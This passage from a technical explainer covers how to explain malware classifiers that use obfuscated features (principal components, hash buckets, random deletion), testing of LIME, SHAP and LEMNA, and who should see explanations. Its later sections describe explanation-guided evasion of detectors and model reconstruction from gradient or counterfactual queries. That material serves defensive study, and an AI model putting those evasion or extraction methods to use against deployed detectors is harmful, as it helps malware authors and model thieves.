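If g has coefficients of 5 for z₁ and 2 for z₂, the coefficient of p is 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.8, and that of q is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6.

To get attributions, the developer multiplies each pixel's coefficient by the pixel's difference from its average. Suppose both pixels average 0.5, and in this image p is 1 and q is 0.2. Then p contributes 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.40 and q contributes 4.6 × (−0.3) = −1.38. The obfuscated features contribute 1.10 and −1.08. Both pairs add up to 0.02, but a developer who had only the obfuscated features' contributions, without the coefficients, could not work out the pixels' contributions.

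The coefficients must also be in the right units. In Patel's setup, LIME reported the effect of raising a feature by one standard deviation rather than one unit, so a developer would have to divide each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation before multiplying by Aᵀ.

The translated explanation can be much longer than the original. For example, a digit classifier's explanation might name only three of its 40 principal components. But each component usually mixes most of the image's 784 pixels, so the translation gives nearly every pixel a score. The developer can display these scores as a heat map, but a malware detector's translated explanation could be a list of thousands of named features, which is hard to use. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if each weight is available.

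### Hash buckets

A score for a hash bucket translates to a list of candidates, which are all the raw features that share the bucket. The developer can shorten the list by checking which of these features the input has.

The toy detector's three buckets had weights of +2 (SMS and music), −1 (contacts and settings) and +3 (root and maps). The table compares each app with an empty one.

| Bucket | Credit in the original malicious app | Credit in the version with music and maps |
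|---|---|---|
| SMS, music | +2, all from SMS | +4: SMS +2, music +2 |
| Contacts, settings | −2: −1 each | −2: −1 each |
| Root, maps | +3, all from root | +6: root +3, maps +3 |
| **Score** | **3** | **8** |

The original app has no music player, so SMS gets all the credit for the first bucket. The evasive app has both features, and they share the credit equally because the classifier receives only their total. This split is correct for the bucketed detector, even though music lowered the score in the original detector.

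Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, narrow their explanations in the same way, although their features are not hashed. An Android app has only a few of the possible features, and they found that the gradient alone highlights many the app lacks. They therefore multiply the gradient by the app's feature vector of ones and zeros, so absent features score zero.

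Absent features can matter, however, if the explanation compares the app with an average app instead of an empty one. Suppose 10% of apps send texts and 50% play music. In the original malicious app, SMS contributes 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, and the lack of a music player contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1. The bucket's score is their sum, 0.8. A developer who attributed the whole score to SMS would understate the effect of sending texts by more than half.

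### When features share a bucket

Translation and end-to-end explanation agree for the toy buckets because the score is a sum, but they can disagree when a decision depends on a combination of features. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an app sends texts, reads contacts and runs root commands, and 0 otherwise. If we start with an empty app and add these features in a random order, the output changes only when we add the last one. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

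If SMS and contacts now share one bucket and root stays on its own, the classifier can make exactly the same decisions by checking that the bucket's total is 2 and that root is present. But g has only two features, and each comes last in half the possible orders, so the bucket gets 1/2 instead of the 2/3 that SMS and contacts had between them.

| | SMS | Contacts | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end explanation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
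| Translation, with the bucket's credit shared equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After translation, running root commands looks twice as important as sending texts, although the classifier needs both equally.

The gap can be much wider. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare several ways of valuing a group of players. If a decision needs m features together and s of them share a bucket, their separate values add up to s/m, but by the formula for a merged group the bucket gets

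1 / (m − s + 1).

With nine of ten features in one bucket, the bucket gets 1/2 instead of 9/10.

Kępczyński and Skibski argue that both adding and merging can misrepresent how members of a group depend on one another. They instead remove the members one at a time and add up the value each has when it is removed. In the example above, SMS is removed first and is worth 1/3. The app can then no longer be flagged, so contacts is worth nothing and the pair gets 1/3 in total. The same two features can get 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3 of the credit, depending on the rule. A developer who wants separate credit for each raw feature should explain the system end to end or, failing that, report the bucket's credit without dividing it.

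### Hashed features in malware datasets

Malware researchers already hash features because Windows programs use a huge variety of names, but most classifiers need a list of fixed length. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides data on 1.1 million Windows files for training malware detectors. The raw features are readable and include the name of every system function that a file imports. The accompanying code hashes library names into 256 buckets, imported function names into 1,024, and exported function names into 128.

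The latest version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), still includes the raw features. It covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and represents each as 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381 in the previous version. It also uses hashing for the Rich header, an undocumented part of many Windows programs that records how they were built.

This hashing is not a defence, because the code is public and has no secret key, but a developer faces the same problem of translation. Suppose a collection of files contains 100,000 different function names. Each of the 1,024 buckets then has about 98 candidates. An example file that Anderson and Roth print has 41 imported functions, so the chance that a given one shares its bucket with another from the same file is only

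1 − (1 − 1/1,024)⁴⁰ ≈ 4%.

A developer who has both the mapping and the raw features of that file could usually trace a bucket's score to a single function, but the mapping alone would leave dozens of possibilities.

Software can recover many of the original feature names. scikit-learn's *HashingVectorizer*, a widely used hashing tool, has no inverse, which its documentation lists as a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features matter most. ELI5, the library that includes TextExplainer, recovers names by hashing a sample of raw inputs and recording which column each name goes to.

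In ELI5's worked example, a classifier sorted online messages into four topics. Its strongest evidence for atheism was a column called x199378, which ELI5 could label "atheism" after processing a random tenth of the training messages. The recovered names also showed that the classifier treated "rutgers" as some of its strongest evidence for Christianity. The word was part of an address in quoted messages, so it would not help classify new messages from elsewhere. One influential column stayed unnamed because none of its words were in the sample.

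A word's weight can also have the opposite sign to its column's weight, because the hashing tool adds some words to their column and subtracts others. For example, one column counted as evidence against medicine, with a weight of −2.150. It held the word "disease", which the tool subtracts, so the word itself was evidence for medicine, with a weight of +2.150. If an input contains two words with opposite signs in the same column, they can cancel to zero, as if neither were present.

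When several names share a column, ELI5 lists them by how often they appear in the sample. The most common name is a reasonable guess when explaining the classifier as a whole, but a particular file may contain a different one. ELI5's tool handles only plain strings, so it would work for EMBER's function names but not for its section features, which combine the name of each program section with a number such as the section's size.

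### Random deletion

With random deletion, the developer has to decide whether to explain one past decision or the system's usual behaviour. A past decision can be explained only if the system recorded the mask it used. Suppose the mask kept SMS, root and maps. The toy malicious app then scored 5, with 2 from SMS and 3 from root. Contacts and settings contributed nothing to the score because they never reached the classifier.

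The developer can explain the classifier's usual behaviour by averaging attributions over many masks. This works for SHAP because Shapley values are linear: the attributions for an average of several models equal the average of their attributions. If the toy detector deletes half its features, each average attribution is half what it would be without deletion.

When more features are deleted, attributions must be averaged over more masks. With 80% deletion, any particular feature gets no credit under four masks in five. For a weighted sum, averaging over 100 masks gives a standard error of about 20% for each attribution, and halving that error takes 400 masks. LEMNA took about 10 seconds per explanation in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so 400 runs would take more than an hour.

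A single end-to-end LIME run can take less computation, provided the system draws a new mask for each variant. The fit then averages over both masks and variants, but it needs more variants for a stable result.

If a detector votes over many masks, the developer can explain the share of votes for "malicious" by averaging the explanations for the individual votes, because that share is itself an average. The averaged explanation does not cover the final step, in which the verdict depends on whether the share passes one half.

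### Transformations without a usable inverse

Some nonlinear transformations have no inverse, and no single matrix describes them. Wang and colleagues wanted a transformation that is hard to invert, which makes translation difficult for the developer as well as the attacker. But the developer can still run it forwards, which is all an end-to-end explanation requires.

ELI5's tutorial on TextExplainer shows how to explain a classifier's output in terms of words when its features are hard to translate back. The system compresses each message to 100 numbers and passes them to a nonlinear classifier, which gets 89% of test messages right. It gave one message about kidney stones a 99.5% chance of being about medicine. TextExplainer made 5,000 copies of the message with random words missing, then trained a simple model to predict the system's output from the remaining words. The tutorial checks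 the explanation by deleting "kidney", "pain" and four other highlighted words from the message, which lowers the probability to 37.6%.

The developer has to include the right raw features. In another test, ELI5's developers made a classifier that depended partly on the word "medication" and partly on whether the message had an odd number of characters. TextExplainer identified the word but missed the effect of length because it tested only words and pairs of words. When the developers added odd and even length as features, the explanation included both the word and the length.

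End-to-end explanations can be slow because every variant has to pass through the whole system. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain a decision by a model with 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network. A slow transformation would add to these times.

A developer who needs many explanations can instead train a surrogate that takes raw features and copies the whole system's outputs. Melis and colleagues, who took the idea from evasion attacks, did this for a random forest, which has no gradient. Their surrogate agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps, and they used its gradient to explain individual decisions. For one harmless app, permission to send texts accounted for 26% of the total attribution and pointed towards malware. The forest still classified the app correctly, because other features pointed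 the other way. The same approach should work when the transformation, not the classifier, blocks the gradient.

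## What can go wrong with a translated explanation?

A translated explanation can be wrong because the explanation tool misidentified what the classifier relied on, or because the translation restored detail that the classifier never received. An accurate explanation can also do harm, because it shows an attacker which features to change. The developer can catch many errors by testing explanations on raw inputs, and can limit the harm by controlling who sees the explanations.

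### Testing an explanation by removing features

Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's decision, so researchers test an explanation's fidelity, which is how well it matches the classifier's behaviour. The simplest test is to remove the features named in the explanation and see whether the decision changes. The toy malicious app scores 4, and the detector flags anything above 2. An explanation based on root commands passes the test because removing them lowers the score to 1, while one based on contacts fails because removing them lowers it only to 3.

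Guo and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on LEMNA. They used four detectors of function starts, trained on 2,200 programs, and a PDF malware detector trained on about 10,000 files. The results below are for the five features LEMNA ranked highest.

| Test | Expected effect of a good explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the features | The classifier changes its answer | Function-start detectors kept their answer at most 25% of the time |
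| Copy them into an input of the opposite class | That input switches class | 75% of PDF cases switched |
| Keep them and randomise all the others | The classifier keeps its answer | It did so 85% to 90% of the time |

Five features are only 2.5% of the 200 bytes that a function-start detector reads at once. LEMNA also imitated the classifiers more closely than LIME. Its typical error in predicting their output was 0.01 to 0.02 for function starts, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME. On PDF malware, the features LIME chose did no better than randomly chosen ones.

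Running such a test on obfuscated features checks the explanation of g but not the translation. Suppose the developer misreads the key of the shuffled toy detector and labels input 2 as SMS when it is root commands. Removing input 2 lowers the score by 3, as the explanation predicts, but the developer still reports the wrong feature. The developer will see the error only by removing SMS from the app itself and running the whole system again, because the score then falls by 2 instead of 3.

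Changes to obfuscated features can also be hard to interpret. One full round of standard AES mixes bytes in groups of four, so blanking one scrambled byte in a classifier like Gmail's would not test the effect of any one raw byte.

### A less favourable test of LEMNA

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared LEMNA with five other methods. They rebuilt two Android malware detectors, one PDF malware detector and one system that finds vulnerabilities in source code. For each explanation, they removed the top features one by one and measured how much of the classifier's original score remained. They also ran each method several times on the same input to see how many of the top features stayed the same. The table gives averages over the four systems.

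| Method | Score remaining (lower is better) | Top features shared between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.454 | 100% | 0.05 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 35% | 0.2 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.600 | 100% | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 29% | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 28% | 4.8 s |

Warnecke and colleagues rated LEMNA weak on all six of their criteria and recommended the two highest-rated methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input features.

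The two teams disagree even about PDF malware, where Warnecke and colleagues found LIME clearly better than LEMNA (0.257 against 0.405, where lower is better). Warnecke's team wrote its own version of LEMNA, explained a network with different layers from Guo's, and fitted three weighted sums instead of six. The number of sums is probably not the reason for the disagreement, since Guo and colleagues saw almost no change when they used four on a function-start detector. On the PDF files, two runs of LEMNA shared only about three of their top ten features, so an analyst who repeated an explanation could get a very different list.

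LIME, SHAP and LEMNA sometimes produce no useful explanation. They learn from altered copies of the input, and Warnecke and colleagues found that they need at least about 5% of those copies to change class. Only 31% of the harmless apps in one Android dataset met this condition, because deleting a few features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For the rest, the explanation could be all zeros. A defence that makes the classifier's answer harder to change, such as a vote over many masks, could make such explanations more common.

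Obfuscation can also make the two recommended methods unusable. Both work backwards through the network, so the developer needs its weights. The developer has the weights of g, but if T is non-differentiable, as Wang and colleagues wanted, the calculation stops at the obfuscated features. If T is a shuffle or a matrix, the developer can translate the result back to the original features. For more complicated transformations, the developer has to choose between the less reliable tools and a surrogate that copies the whole system.

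A surrogate has its own errors. When Warnecke and colleagues explained surrogates of their networks, about 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original for Android malware, and about 55% for PDF malware. Those surrogates received the same features as the originals, so one that also had to imitate T might match less well.

### Features that depend on one another

To measure a feature's contribution, SHAP has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. The interventional version takes these values from unrelated files, while the conditional version uses values typical of files that share the features it has kept. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, argue that both versions can mislead because a program's features are not independent. For example, packing a program, which compresses or encrypts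 its code, changes its byte counts, text strings and entropy (how random the bytes look) all at once.

Interventional SHAP might combine the byte counts of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one. The classifier was not trained on such files, so its output may mean little. Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever groups of features are statistically dependent, the mixed files follow a different distribution from real ones. They did not measure how much this distorted the explanations in their experiments.

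Conditional SHAP avoids impossible files but spreads credit to features the classifier does not use. If m features carry exactly the same information and the classifier uses only one, each receives

φ = [f(x) − average of f] / m.

Suppose a detector checks only whether an app sends texts, and adds 2 to the app's score if it does. If 10% of apps send texts, the average contribution is 0.2, so the SMS feature gets an attribution of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for an app that sends them. If the data also contains nine exact copies of that feature, the original and each copy get 0.18.

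A feature can receive credit without being an exact copy of one the detector uses. If 60% of the apps that read contacts also send texts, reading contacts gets ½(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.5, although the detector never checks it. In a collection where only 2% of those apps send texts, it gets ½(0.04 − 0.2) = −0.08, so the same unused feature would look suspicious in one collection and harmless in the other.

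Mohseni and colleagues looked for dependence between feature groups in three collections of Windows programs. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the strongest correlations were among byte counts, strings and byte entropy. For EMBER2024, they instead measured how much two groups reveal together beyond what each reveals alone, and found values of up to about 0.20 bits among groups describing a file's structure and signature. This is weaker evidence of dependence, because independent features can also reveal more together than alone. For example, two independent coin tosses together determine whether the coins match, though neither toss alone gives any information about that.

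They tested duplicated features only on EMBER-2018. Copying 20 features cut the originals' total attribution in a LightGBM detector from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, which is close to the 50% that the formula predicts for one copy each. With up to 100 copies per group, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% and others gaining. The detectors' accuracy did not change.

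Part of this shift may reflect a real change in the detectors. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how each training algorithm selects between identical columns, which implies that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. The retrained detectors may have used some of the copies, in which case SHAP's attributions to those copies would be correct.

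Some obfuscation schemes duplicate features. Li and colleagues' simple hash draws 256 samples of 128 features from a list of 13,596, so each raw feature appears about 2.4 times on average. The developer can use the mapping to find the copies and add their scores together.

Principal component analysis removes correlations between features, but it makes impossible combinations easy to produce. In the earlier two-pixel example, z₁ = 0.8p + 0.6q and z₂ = −0.6p + 0.8q. An image with two white pixels has z₁ = 1.4 and z₂ = 0.2, and one with a black pixel and a white pixel, in that order, has z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 0.8. Combining z₁ from the first image with z₂ from the second gives q = 1.48, which is almost 50% brighter than white. An end-to-end explanation mixes raw pixels, so each pixel stays within the range of real brightness values, but the resulting image may still be one that no camera would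 take.

### When the translation adds detail

Even an ordinary change of encoding can alter an explanation. In *Impact of Feature Encoding on Malware Classification Explainability*, Manai, Mejri and Fattahi (2023) trained XGBoost on 19,611 Windows files, about three-quarters of them malicious. One version stored each feature as a single column of numbers. The other used one-hot encoding, which gives every value of a feature its own yes-or-no column, and this turned the ten most important features into 16,087 columns. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.5% with one-hot encoding.

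When each feature had a single column, SHAP ranked a file's minor operating-system version fifth, with an average score of almost 0.6. With one-hot encoding, the column for version 3 ranked first, with more than 1.2, while the column for version 1 scored almost 0.2. An analyst could examine the files with version 3 separately. Each encoding produced a different model, so the change in ranking does not come from the encoding alone. Manai and colleagues also suggest that one-hot encoding saves analysts time, but they infer this from rule files that were 20% shorter and did not measure how long analysts took.

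One-hot encoding preserves the distinction between version 1 and version 3, but many obfuscation schemes merge such values. Translating an explanation of a classifier trained on merged values can make the classifier look more discriminating than it is. In the toy detector with three buckets, SMS and a music player share a bucket, so either one adds 2 to the score. For the original malicious app, the translated explanation gives SMS a score of 2. It passes the fidelity test because removing SMS does lower the score by 2. But an analyst might conclude that the detector has learned to recognise text messaging, when a music player would have had the same effect. To find this out, the developer has to swap SMS for other features in its bucket as well as removing it.

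Warnecke and colleagues describe a similar problem in the detector of software vulnerabilities, which replaces the numbers in a program with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1. In one example, the program would have written 100 characters into a space for 50. The explanation highlighted the two placeholders, which an analyst looking at the original code would naturally read as 50 and 100. The network had received neither number, so its decision could not have depended on one being larger.

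### What an explanation gives an attacker

The explanations of the PDF detector showed that it relied mainly on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it. Shu and Yan similarly used LIME to guide their evasion attacks. Amich and Eshete (2021) found in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* that on average 36% of an attack's feature changes pushed the classifier towards the correct answer, so an attacker with good explanations could leave those changes out.

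Explanations can also give away the model itself. One gradient explanation of the toy detector would reveal all six of its weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(aᵢ · x, 0),

where the sum runs over h hidden units, aᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and wᵢ is that unit's weight in the output. Each unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network behaves like a weighted sum and its gradient stays constant. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by wᵢaᵢ. The attacker moves along a random line through the space of inputs, finds each point where the gradient changes by repeatedly halving the search interval, and reads the unit's weights from the difference. A further step works out the signs.

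If the lists aᵢ are linearly independent, this takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features an input has. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs needs on the order of d × h queries for d features.

The approach also worked on larger networks, where Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the gradients. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. Two bigger networks took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as with predictions alone. Some explanation tools smooth the gradient by averaging it over noisy versions of the input, but this gave almost no protection.

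Translating an explanation can undo the defence. When T is a matrix A, the translated coefficients Aᵀb are the gradient of the whole system with respect to the raw features, so an attacker who receives them does not need to know or approximate A.

Leaving the explanation untranslated is also unsafe. Suppose the shuffled toy detector's scores are explained by input number. If an attacker submits an app that only runs root commands, the explanation assigns 3 to input 2 and nothing to the rest, so input 2 must represent root commands. Five such apps, each with a different behaviour, reveal the whole secret order. Taran and colleagues require that an attacker never see the output of T, and these explanations would break that rule.

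Later research has found more ways for explanations to leak information. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies, most of them about copying models. Others used explanations to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct someone's private input. The benefit to the attacker varies widely, and many studies changed the attack method too, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. In one of the cleaner comparisons, adding explanations to predictions raised a copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

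Switching explanations off would not stop attackers who build their own explanations from the classifier's predictions. Stored explanations are also sensitive. In some attacks that Oksuz and colleagues describe, the attacker studies explanations of their own inputs and then uses another person's leaked explanation to infer that person's data.

### Who should see the explanation?

Guo and colleagues defend LEMNA by comparing it to fuzzing, a bug-finding technique that criminals can also use, and their experiments give the comparison some support. They used LEMNA to find the bytes that led to each mistake by the four function-start detectors, then created extra training examples with those bytes randomised. Retraining on these examples reduced total errors from 445 to 227. They appear to have measured this on the files whose errors they had corrected, so the improvement on new files could be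 smaller.

The comparison with fuzzing is weaker for features that the classifier needs. A vendor can usually fix a software bug without losing anything, but a PDF detector that stopped using JavaScript as evidence would probably miss more malware. The fuzzing argument also supports publishing the tool, but it does not oblige a company to publish what the tool finds in its own classifier. Feature obfuscation lets the company keep an advantage that fuzzing does not offer, because only its staff have the mapping.

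Access can then depend on what each person has to do.

| Person | What they need | What an attacker could gain from them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The mapping, any key, the weights of g and the raw inputs | Everything required for a white-box attack |
| Analyst | Translated explanations of the files under investigation | The most influential features and, from enough reports, an approximate copy of the model |
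| Outside user | The label | Whatever repeated queries reveal |

The analyst does not need the mapping, because a protected server can hold it, translate each explanation and return only the main features. A log of requests would show whether someone was collecting explanations in bulk. An outside auditor does not need the mapping either and can instead test the system end to end under supervision. Warnecke and colleagues recommend methods that require only inputs and outputs for auditing proprietary systems.

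Showing outsiders only a label suits malware detection, where the person submitting a file may be its author. It is harder to justify when a classifier makes decisions about people. Milli and colleagues note the growing demand for explanations in medicine, employment and criminal justice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Refusing a loan can count as such a decision, though a verdict on a file usually will not. Scores for obfuscated features would mean little to the loan applicant, so the lender would have to translate them.

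The most useful explanation for the applicant may also be the most useful for an attacker. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. For the toy malicious app, the change would be adding a music player and a map, which is how its author evaded the detector. In one attack in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy of the model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

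A lender can reduce this risk by explaining each decision once, to the applicant, and giving only the main reasons. An attacker would then have to make a new application for every explanation. Limiting the detail matters as much as limiting the number of explanations, because a single complete list of coefficients is enough to copy a model that is a weighted sum.
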